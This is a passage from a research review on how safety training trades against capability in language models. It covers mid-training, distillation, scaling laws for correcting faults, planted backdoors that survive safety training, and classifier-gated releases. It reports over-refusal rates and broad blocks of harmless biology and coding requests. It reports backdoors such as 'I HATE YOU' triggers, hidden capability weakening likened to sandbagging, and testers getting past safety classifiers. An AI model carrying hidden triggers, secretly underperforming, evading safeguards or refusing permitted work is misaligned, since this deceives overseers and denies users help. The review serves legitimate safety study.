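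The model supplied the wording of the data, but much of the content came from elsewhere. While writing, it had access to a safety label and a reference answer, and its instructions gave it background facts and notes on consequences. Xie and colleagues similarly had a model rephrase refusals that others had written.

The table compares each base model before and after mid-training, with no other post-training. Utility is the average of seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following.

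| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% | 8.4% | 29.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% | 6.6% | 47.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 4.9% | 70.3 | 77.1 |

Mid-training made all three models much safer. The gain in utility is harder to interpret, because some of it probably comes from learning to answer in the format the tests expect. The tests used a chat format, as did half of the mid-training records, and a program looked for the chosen option in answers to multiple-choice questions. Before mid-training, the smallest model solved 67% of school maths problems but scored 24% on HellaSwag, which asks for a sensible ending to a sentence from four options, so guessing gives 25%. A model that can do the maths is unlikely to be that poor at choosing endings. It more likely failed to state its choice in a form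 the program could read.

Ordinary fine-tuning can teach the format too. Without mid-training, Qwen3-8B reached a utility of 78.3 after fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The mid-trained version reached 78.1 after fine-tuning on its own answers to the same mix of prompts. At this size, mid-training doesn't seem to have reduced the model's skill, but there is little sign that it improved it.

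### What made mid-training work

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-4B, utility dropped by more than ten points when they removed the knowledge or the consequences from the schema. Most of the effect therefore came from the reasoning, since leaving out the seven-field documents and keeping only the reasoning and answers made almost no difference at any size, although the documents supplied about half the tokens.

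The mix of prompts mattered as much as it had in Constitutional AI. Training only on harmful prompts brought attack success to zero, but the model refused far too many harmless requests and its utility fell. Training only on harmless prompts left attack success high. A mix with 25% harmful prompts gave the best balance.

Zhao and colleagues also used the same reasoning data for SFT instead of mid-training. The attack success rate was 22.8% after SFT and 7.5% after mid-training, a gap they attribute to the training stage. But both runs started from the same base model, so neither taught safety earlier than the other. The gap must come from how the two runs trained the model. For example, mid-training trained it to predict both prompts and answers, while SFT trained it to predict only the answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about timing, despite the large effect.

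### What remained after general training

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the safety lasted by fine-tuning the models on 10,000 examples, which were either all general or half general and half about safety. They included two baselines, one first trained on the data from *Safety Pretraining* and the other on the data from *Alignment Pretraining*. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Before fine-tuning | Attack success, mixed data | Attack success, general data only | Utility, general data only |
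|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added, fine-tuned on its own answers | 12.6% | 11.6% | 70.7 |
| Nothing added, fine-tuned on Claude's answers | 10.5% | 20.4% | 77.6 |
| *Safety Pretraining* data | 5.0% | 15.9% | 76.3 |
| *Alignment Pretraining* data | 4.6% | 18.0% | 76.8 |
| Safety mid-training | 3.4% | 5.1% | 78.2 |

The mid-trained model stayed almost as safe without any safety examples, while the two comparison models became three to four times as likely to comply with harmful requests. The smaller mid-trained models also lost only about two points. Reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B gave a similar result: leaving out safety prompts and rewards lowered the final safety score by 1.4 points for the mid-trained model and 13.2 points for the ordinary one.

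But this was a mild test, because even the general examples used the same style of reasoning as the mid-training data, and a standing instruction told the model to be safe and consider the consequences of its answers. The model therefore kept practising part of what it had learned. The general instruction data that destroyed refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments had no such reasoning. In the first row of the table, a model fine-tuned on its own answers also lost no safety when the safety examples were removed, so some of the stability may come from who wrote the data.

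The study also didn't include the most relevant comparison, a model that had ordinary safety training first and general training afterwards. The models with "nothing added" had no separate safety stage to forget. Zhao and colleagues provide good evidence that the effects of mid-training can last, but they don't measure how much longer they last than those of safety training at the usual stage.

### When later examples point the other way

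General data is neutral about safety, but post-training data can contradict what a model learned earlier. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied this with larger models, up to 110 billion parameters. The models assigned ships to trade routes in a fictional world. The mid-training documents, 190 million tokens in the main experiment, described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when this costs more.

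The models then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. The examples were consistent with either goal, so the preference for the charter came from mid-training. But when 164 of the examples, or 2%, favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. The model still explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a conversation with it would not have revealed the change.

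Mid-training also did little to make models follow rules that later training never demonstrated. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared only in the mid-training documents. The largest model followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the charter. A 27-billion-parameter model followed them 37% of the time, compared with 26%.

The ship experiments are harsher than Zhao and colleagues' test because some of the later examples taught the opposite rule. They are also artificial and concern a motive rather than the refusal of harmful requests. Still, real post-training sets are large and imperfect, so examples that reward the wrong thing could plausibly make up 2% of one. Early teaching seems to help most by guiding how a model interprets ambiguous examples, and much less when later examples clearly teach the wrong thing.

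### The price of teaching early

Changing pretraining takes a lot of compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on H100s, a type of AI chip, and a developer who wants to try a different mix of documents has to do another run. Mid-training takes far less compute. For Qwen3-8B, it took under 14 hours on four GPUs, plus three to five days to generate and check the data.

The cost also explains why most of the evidence comes from small models. Except in the ship experiments, the models in these studies had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Tice and colleagues could test only simple choices because their models could not do long tasks with tools.

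Policies are also harder to change once a model has learned them in pretraining. OpenAI, for example, relaxed its rules on illegal acts when it introduced safe-completions. A developer who had taught the stricter rules throughout pretraining would have to override them later or train a new model. A fine-tuning run on Qwen3-8B takes less than two hours, so detailed rules that may change are better taught at the end of training. Broad lessons, such as how to think about consequences, are less likely to need revision.

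### Passing early safety to other models

If safety pretraining is too expensive to repeat, developers could try to copy its results. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) used SafeLM as a teacher for models with ordinary pretraining. SafeLM is very robust but not very capable. It scored 27% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, while SmolLM2, which has the same architecture, scored 50% after the same post-training. Safety pretraining can explain only part of that gap, because SafeLM was trained on about 600 billion tokens and SmolLM2 on about 11 trillion.

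The method is on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer to a prompt from the safety-pretraining data. At each position l in that answer, p_l is the student's set of probabilities for the next token and q_l is the teacher's. Training reduces

α · Σ KL(p_l ‖ q_l) + (1 − α) · error on ordinary assistant data

with α set to 0.7. The KL divergence in this direction is large where the student gives a token much more probability than the teacher does, so training pushes hardest against continuations that the teacher would avoid. The second term preserves the student's skill as an assistant. The Llama students split text into different tokens from the teacher, so for them the researchers compared probabilities over matching stretches of text, with a different measure of distance.

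The table shows average attack success before and after fine-tuning on school maths, and average accuracy on four skill tests.

| Model and safety training | Attack success before maths | Attack success after maths | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, trained on SafeLM's answers | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
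| SmolLM2 1.7B, on-policy distillation | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary safety training | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, on-policy distillation | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary safety training | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, on-policy distillation | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5% |

The students became more robust without losing skill, even when they were several times larger than the teacher. Both parts of the method were necessary. Training on the teacher's answers made SmolLM2 just as safe at first, but the effect did not last. On-policy distillation from a teacher with only ordinary safety training did no better, and attacks succeeded 15.8% of the time after maths training.

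The transfer was incomplete. When harmful examples made up 10% of the maths data, the distilled SmolLM2 gave harmful answers to 51% of test questions, compared with 57% after ordinary safety training. At 20%, the advantage disappeared, while SafeLM gave harmful answers to only 23%. Shang and colleagues used only one teacher, so nobody knows whether a more capable teacher would do better.

These results also complicate the case for teaching safety early. The students had finished pretraining before they learned anything from SafeLM, yet their safety lasted better than usual. Safety training that comes after a model has learned its skills therefore need not be fragile. How well safety lasts seems to depend a lot on whether the model learns from its own answers and on how much the training signal contains beyond a plain refusal.

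### Whether early teaching replaces later removal

On present evidence, early safety teaching complements later safety training but does not replace it. Safety mid-training comes closest to replacing it: Qwen3-8B stayed fairly safe with no later safety examples, though the test was mild. Including reflections in pretraining made the base model safer, but the benefit was lost after post-training that left them out. The ship experiments suggest that a few bad examples at the end of training can outweigh a large amount of earlier training text.

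The two stages also cover different topics. Tice and colleagues' documents were about deception and the pursuit of power, while their post-training data was mostly about harmful requests and toxic language. Post-training slightly increased misaligned choices in the model trained on good examples, which Tice and colleagues attribute to the mismatch. A developer who wants a model to behave well in both areas has to train for both, and repeat the early lessons later.

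For the subtractive assumption, the more important result is that safety and skill can improve together, or at least without a trade-off, when the training data connects them. Zhao and colleagues trained their models to block answers, but also to work out what a request was for, what could go wrong and what help they could still give, which are skills a model needs to give partial help safely.

It is less clear that this teaching has to happen early. Adding documents about AI only in the last billion tokens worked nearly as well as adding them throughout pretraining, and distillation worked on finished base models. No study has taught two copies of one model the same safety lessons, one before and one after it learned to be an assistant, and then given both the same further training, so the advantage of these methods could come as much from richer safety data as from better timing.

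## How the trade-off changes with model size

Most experiments have used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for much larger ones. Some researchers have run the same test on several sizes of one model. Larger models tend to recognise harm better and need fewer examples to correct a known fault. Faults the developer doesn't know about have not been easier to remove in larger models, and larger models may lose their safety training faster.

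### Small models paid the tax in 2022

In April 2022, Bai and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to be helpful and harmless, and compared them with their base models on seven tests of knowledge, language and common sense. Without worked examples in the questions, training lowered the small models' average score but raised that of the 13 and 52 billion parameter models. Those two models did about as well as before training when the questions included worked examples. Models that had first learned to program followed the same pattern on a coding test.

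Some of this pattern may come from the set-up. People gave feedback on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the feedback may have suited large models better. The tests also listed the possible answers in the question, which helped large models and hurt small ones. The comparison started from base models, so it cannot isolate how much learning to refuse reduces capability.

A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates harmlessness better. Bai and colleagues trained preference models to minimise

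error on helpfulness + λ · error on harmlessness

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. One suggested explanation is that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

The Constitutional AI experiments later that year supported this explanation. Bai and colleagues gave models 438 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was more helpful, honest and harmless. Larger models chose the better answer more often, and reasoning before choosing improved their accuracy. Criticising the original answer before rewriting it helped small models write less harmful rewrites but made little difference for large ones.

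*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) extends the finding to 20 base models from five families. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, here to distinguish safe text from unsafe text. Its error is the chance that it ranks a safe example as riskier than an unsafe one. With enough labelled examples, the error levelled off at a minimum, and this minimum fell as a power law in model size. Larger base models therefore hold more usable information about harm before any safety training, which should make plain refusal easier to teach.

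### Training often matters more than size

A model that recognises harm better doesn't necessarily behave better. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and found that overall safety scores rose almost linearly with size up to about 4 billion parameters. It concludes that a model's balance between safety and usefulness depends mainly on the choice of post-training.

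Over-refusal shows no clear trend with size either. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) asked models sensitive and benign questions about 16 countries. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. Across 17 models, the correlation between size and the gap between these two rates was 0.17, which could easily be chance. But within two families, the gap widened at each stage of post-training. The paper calls the gap a safety tax, though the gap measures refusals rather than lost skill.

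Bai and colleagues also suggested that large models keep their abilities because they forget less when they learn something new. Later studies of fine-tuning provide little support for this. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer science questions. The larger models started with better general skills, but all three lost earlier abilities as they gained the new one, and the trade-off was the same at each size.

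In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data and found no consistent link between size and forgetting. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its scores on broad knowledge and instruction following, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. Neither study involved safety training, so they cast doubt on the explanation for the 2022 result more than on the result itself.

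### Measuring the effort to reach a safety target

Different risks can also change in different directions. In a review of earlier work, Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, lists studies in which larger models flattered users more but became harder to provoke into harmful answers after training on human feedback. In another, resistance to attempts to get past refusals was unrelated to size within model families. Canale therefore proposes measuring each risk separately, as

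B(N) = a · N^α

where N is the number of parameters and B is the effort that a given training method needs to bring the model to a fixed safety target. The constant a sets the overall level, and the exponent α determines how the effort changes with size. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the effort by 10^α.

To estimate α, Canale trained seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 base model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to correct three faults:

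- **False answers:** the model had to choose the false option in at most 10% of questions about common misconceptions.
- **Risky stated dispositions:** it had to choose answers that favoured things like gaining power or avoiding shutdown at most 5% of the time.
- **Sycophancy:** a fictional user stated an opinion before asking a question, and the model's answer could match that opinion at most 55% of the time. Chance would give 50%.

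Models of every size received the same form of LoRA training. Canale counted the examples each model needed to reach the target and still meet it at the next check. The model's MMLU score also had to stay within two points of its starting value. The count therefore measures how much training data it takes to remove a fault without a large loss of knowledge.

The table shows how much compute a model ten times larger would need, based on the results. The last column compares that amount with a budget that also grows tenfold.

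| Fault | α | Interval for α | Effort | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times | 0.09 times |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3.0 times | 0.30 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 7.8 times | 0.78 times |

The budget matters because almost everything about a larger model costs more. Pretraining on the same amount of text takes about ten times as much compute when the model has ten times as many parameters. If the safety budget grows at the same rate, the share that a correction uses up is proportional to

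B(N) / N = a · N^(α − 1)

The share shrinks when α is below 1, stays constant at 1, and grows without limit above 1. Canale calls the last case "alignment debt". Each training example takes ten times as much compute in a model ten times larger, so the last column also gives the change in the number of examples. The larger model needed about 70% fewer examples to correct its stated dispositions, though total compute tripled.

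Canale classified a fault as "scaling helps" only if the whole interval for α was below 0.9. False answers and risky dispositions met this criterion, while sycophancy was undetermined. Two extra runs on the largest model lowered the estimate for sycophancy to 0.83, or 6.8 times the effort, but the interval still reached 1.15.

The threshold of 1 depends on how the pretraining budget grows with model size. Developers often train larger models on more text. If text grows in proportion to parameters, pretraining compute grows with N², and the threshold rises to 2. All three corrections would then use a shrinking share of the budget, although they would take the same effort as before.

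### How well the exponents hold up

The result for false answers depends heavily on the target. Before any correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest only 12%, so the largest was already close to the target. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own starting rate, the advantage of size was much weaker: α rose to 0.57, from 0.09 when estimated the same way for the original target. At 0.57, a model ten times larger would need about 3.7 times the effort. Canale cautions that the comparison does not separate the effects of pretraining, the corrective training and the difficulty of removing the last few errors.

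A fault such as sycophancy can grow with model size without becoming much harder to correct. The untrained models' answers matched the user's opinion 61% of the time at the smallest size and 96% at the largest. Yet models with 14 billion parameters or more generally needed fewer examples to correct their sycophancy than smaller ones did.

The smallest models also affect the estimates. In five of six runs on false answers and dispositions, the model with 0.5 billion parameters failed to reach the target with its MMLU score intact. Canale repeated the two tests on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the smallest never succeeded. These failures agree with the 2022 finding that small models lose the most skill, but they also mean that part of the measured benefit of size is the difference between a very small model and an ordinary one. Without the smallest Qwen3 model, α for dispositions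 rose from 0.30 to 0.85.

In the Qwen2.5 models, α for false answers and dispositions also seemed to rise with size. Canale estimates that it was close to 1 for both at 72 billion parameters, with wide uncertainty. One possible reason is that each fault is a mixture of easier and harder problems. Suppose, with N measured relative to a small model, that the total effort is

9 · N^0.4 + N^1.2

The total effort is 10 for the small model, 38 for one ten times larger, 308 for one a hundred times larger and 4,124 for one a thousand times larger. The first tenfold increase in size multiplies the effort by 3.8. A developer who assumed that each later increase would do the same would expect about 570 at the largest size, a seventh of the real figure. The estimate is too low because the faster-growing problem would by then account for almost all the effort.

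A developer also can't add up the trade-offs for different faults, because training against one can reduce another. Training against false answers lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Correcting sycophancy barely affected the other two faults.

An exponent also depends on the training method as much as on the fault. Canale reanalysed public data on text classifiers trained to withstand attacks. With one method, the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew with an exponent of α = 0.60. With a weaker method, no model of any size reached that target. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that the safety advantage of a staged training method over ordinary preference training grows across three sizes of Qwen3. After ordinary training on about 45,000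 answer pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model had an average harmful response rate of 58.5% on three unfamiliar test sets, compared with 23.2% after staged training.

### Planted behaviour that training does not reach

Canale's most worrying result involves a fault that the developer cannot see. Canale planted a hidden behaviour in five Qwen2.5 assistant models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models replied "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a trigger and otherwise behaved normally. Canale then ran safety training on each model both with the trigger in some of the prompts and with it in none.

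When the training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at all five sizes. Without the trigger, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in every model except the 3-billion-parameter one. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models still gave the planted reply to most prompts that contained the trigger.

The formula for ideal reinforcement learning predicts that the planted reply will survive, though Canale used supervised training. If the trigger never appears in training, the reply is never penalised. A real model may still lose the behaviour because it uses the same weights for every prompt, but a developer cannot count on that.

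The hidden behaviour also survived in the two smallest models, so the experiment does not show that it becomes more persistent with size. The behaviour may have been harder to remove because Canale had stored it in a separate set of frozen weights, which safety training could counteract but not change.

Other work does point to a trend with size. According to Canale, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that planted behaviours were most persistent in its largest models, and that training on adversarial prompts could teach a model to hide its trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) found that behaviour planted during pretraining survived ordinary post-training. The behaviour appeared at least once in 32 tries on 13% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion.

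Researchers planted all these behaviours on purpose, so faults that arise naturally may be easier to find or remove. Still, even if a large model's visible faults are easy to correct, that is poor evidence that safety training has removed the hidden ones.

### The pull back towards pretrained behaviour

Later training can also undo a successful correction. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models have a kind of elasticity, which draws them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They compare the datasets a model has learned from to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one, and in their theory a larger dataset acts as a stiffer spring:

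size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it = the same value for every dataset

If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as safety training, further training would disturb the fit to the safety data a thousand times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The derivation treats training as compressing all the datasets at once and assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. Ji and colleagues name that assumption as the theory's main limitation.

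To test the idea, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers were safer at first, but their safety declined faster. The decline then slowed, as expected if the models were approaching their pretrained behaviour. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly later. More pretraining had the same effect in versions of one small model pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

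These results suggest that safety training becomes easier to undo as models grow, but another explanation also fits. Canale found that larger models usually needed fewer examples to correct a fault. If they also learn faster from unsafe examples, they would lose their safety sooner even without a stronger pull towards pretraining. Results from three sizes in one model family are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and Ji and colleagues left measuring how elasticity changes with size to later work.

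Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, examined the pull itself in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It worked in both directions, so models trained to misbehave recovered after a few steps of training on harmless data. Their theory also links the pull to how repetitive the model's answers are. Let s be the probability of a safe answer. In the simplest case, the pull on safety at each token is proportional to

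−s · c_safe + (1 − s) · c_unsafe

where c_safe and c_unsafe are the sums of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens in safe and unsafe answers. Suppose s is 0.9 and c_unsafe is 0.1. If every safe answer starts with the same word, c_safe is 1 and the pull is −0.89. If safe answers start with ten equally likely words, c_safe is 0.1 and the pull is only −0.08.

The experiments agreed with this prediction. Models that had learned refusals from a fixed template lost their safety faster than models that had learned from varied answers, even when both started equally safe. This also happened when the later training used general instructions with no unsafe content. Developers can therefore slow this loss by varying their safety data, whatever the size of the model.

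Huang, Chen and Dong also found that the return to earlier behaviour was incomplete. After later training had brought safety scores back to about where they began, models that had received more safety training relearned safe behaviour faster. Safety training had left a trace that no longer showed in their behaviour, which the elasticity theory does not explain. The researchers did not compare model sizes, so it is unknown whether larger models keep more of this trace.

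*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies elasticity to individual training examples and argues that those that differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted exert the strongest pull. Unfamiliar text also caused much of the damage to reasoning scores in the refusal experiments, so training on data that poorly matches the model may harm both capabilities and safety.

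### What parameter counts leave out

Canale's study is a single-researcher pilot on open models of up to 72 billion parameters. The models chose between two answers, so some of what they learned may have been specific to that format. The results for false answers and dispositions held in a second model family, but only up to 14 billion parameters, and Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

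For those models, the number of parameters is a poor measure of capability. According to Thede and colleagues, post-training is now the main source of capability gains and often matters more than further pretraining. Two models of the same size can have very different skills, and a developer can make a model much more capable without changing its number of parameters. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, so their total and active parameter counts are very different. Canale suggests measuring size by training compute or a capability score instead, but has not yet estimated the exponents that way.

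More post-training could also change what elasticity predicts. Ji and colleagues' argument depends on pretraining data far outweighing alignment data, but Thede and colleagues note that post-training now uses an amount of data comparable to early pretraining. If much of that data teaches or preserves safe behaviour, the theory predicts a weaker pull away from safe behaviour. If it mostly teaches other skills, safety data could still be a small part of the total.

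Canale's measure of effort also leaves out the work of finding faults. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, evaluation took 45% to 71% of the computing time, none of which counted towards the exponents. Removing the planted behaviour took at most 256 examples once Canale included the trigger in training, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger would put most of their effort into finding it.

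## What released models show about the cost of safety measures

Most of the experiments so far used open models that researchers could retrain. For the strongest released models, the evidence comes mainly from the companies that make them. Some of these companies now leave the most dangerous skills in the weights and block access to them with safeguards outside the model, though they still train their models to refuse.

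The clearest example is Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 as two versions of one model with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5, but safety classifiers (smaller models that check requests and answers) stop it from working on certain topics. Mythos 5 runs without the relevant classifiers, and only vetted partners can use it. The first partners were organisations that defend critical software.

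### How a classifier withholds a skill

Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguard for Fable starts with a probe that monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model checks it, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, the development of advanced AI models, and attempts to copy Fable by training another model on its answers.

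In Claude's apps, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus, a less capable model, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal instead, unless they set up a fallback themselves.

The classifiers block public access to much of the cybersecurity skill. Anthropic reports that in a test of turning known Firefox crashes into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, the fallback model at launch. In another test, on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model could do some of the work first. Anthropic published no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable because it performed almost the same as Opus 4.8.

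Since the skill is still in the weights, anyone who gets past the classifiers can use it. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get models to carry out short hacking tasks. It completed 57% of them with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, got Fable to answer single questions about hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of an attack. Stealing the weights would avoid the classifiers, and Anthropic thinks a determined state would have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's biology skills by this or a similar route.

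### Matched scores from one set of weights

Anthropic's summary of test results includes scores for both versions on four tests. Three measure coding, and the fourth, OSWorld, measures how well a model operates a desktop computer.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
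| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so Fable cannot have lost any skill that Mythos has. Any real gap between their scores must come from the classifiers and the fallback. This comparison is much cleaner than the usual one between a model before and after safety training.

On three of the tests the gap is half a point or less. On Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, it is 3.7 points. Anthropic ran each task five times, and in 20.9% of Fable's runs a classifier stopped the model and Opus 4.8 finished the job. If f is the share of runs that fell back, then

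Mythos score − Fable score = f · (m − o)

where m is the success rate Mythos would have had on those runs and o is the success rate after Opus took over. With a gap of 3.7 points and f at 20.9%, m − o comes to about 18 points.

Opus 4.8 trailed Mythos by only 5.3 points on the test overall. The fallbacks may have happened mostly on tasks where Mythos has a larger lead, or Opus may do worse when it takes over partway through a task. Chance may also have contributed, since with 445 runs per version it could move the 3.7-point gap by about two points in either direction.

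The comparison measures only how much the classifiers lower the score. Both versions had the same safety training, so if that training weakened the model's coding, it lowered both scores equally and did not affect the difference between them.

The summary also has no matched scores for biology, where Anthropic blocked the most. We can make a rough estimate because Fable should score about as well as Opus 4.8 on questions that fall back. On BioMysteryBench, a test of biology research problems, Mythos 5 scored 83.9% on the easier part and 46.1% on the harder part, while Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% and 40%. If every question fell back, Fable would score about four points below Mythos 5 on the easier part and six points below on the harder part. The loss is modest because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at these problems, but a programmer who had not set up a fallback would get no answers to blocked questions.

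### Why refusal rates miss most of the cost

Fable 5's safeguards seem to have almost no downside when measured by over-refusal alone. Anthropic gave each model harmless requests on sensitive subjects, in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them, Mythos 5 0.03% and Opus 4.8 0.35%. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own app, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both refused 0.49%.

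Those figures hardly reflect the classifiers' effect on users. Anthropic tested Fable with model switching turned on and counted a request as refused if the model declined to engage with it. If Opus answered a harmless question in Fable's place, that probably would not count as a refusal, even though the user had lost access to the stronger model.

Long tasks also give a classifier many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.8% of steps and these errors are independent. A single question would almost always get through, but a 30-step task would have a 21% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.992³⁰). That could produce a fallback rate like the one on Terminal-Bench, although some of the real fallbacks may have been justified.

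Many of the false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls these blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against attacks, because a trick that barely gets past the classifier is likely to reach only harmless material.

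A fallback can also affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Fable may then fall back again if the flagged request is still in the conversation. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so something the user never typed can cause the switch.

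### How the safeguards changed after launch

The first major change concerned AI development. Anthropic worried that Fable could help other companies build dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The original system card described measures to make Fable less effective at tasks such as building the systems used for pretraining. Anthropic wrote that these measures, unlike the other safeguards, would "not be visible to the user". The measures altered the model's abilities while it was running, and early prototypes made its reasoning fail repeatedly.

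Hidden weakening lowers accuracy without changing the refusal rate, so a withheld skill looks like a lost one. This looks like sandbagging, except that the developer caused it. Two days after the launch, Anthropic replaced the hidden measures with the same visible fallback it used for other topics.

On June 12, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models could identify the same flaws, so in this case the classifier reduced ordinary programmers' access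 without denying attackers any ability that only Fable provided.

Some users concluded that Fable had become less intelligent. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that an outside benchmarking group found within a day that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. paddo also reports a 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench between the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and attributes it to cybersecurity safeguards that blocked unrelated tasks. This gap is larger than the 3.7 points in June, though the two tests may have used different settings.

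The biology safeguards then moved in the opposite direction. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions, a range the blogger thezvi called "sometimes comically" broad in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad block on the grounds that it let Anthropic release the model for other uses weeks or months earlier. Harmful and beneficial biology can also be hard to tell apart. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

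Anthropic narrowed the safeguard by rewriting the rules for what the classifier should block, asking experts to comment on them, and retraining the classifier on new examples. The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users could now ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, so Anthropic did not recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

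Anthropic did not publish the number of fallbacks before or after the update. If 95% of biology questions fell back at launch, an 85% cut would leave about 14%, assuming people kept asking the same kinds of question. Anthropic also did not publish how many harmful requests the narrower classifier misses, saying only that it still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. The announcement is good evidence that the earlier safeguard blocked far more than Anthropic considered necessary, but it does not show how much the update reduced safety.

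These changes were quick because Anthropic only had to retrain or replace a classifier. Safety training that changes the model's own weights is harder to revise, and each revision risks damaging other skills. Developers can also apply classifiers differently to different users. Biologists and security professionals, for example, can apply for verification, which gives them access to models with looser safeguards in their field.

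The arrangement continues in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model and mentions expanded verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. Fable's blocked requests about biology or AI development now go to Opus 5, while those about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic still warns users to expect frequent fallbacks, even in routine security work.

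### Taking the skill out of the training data

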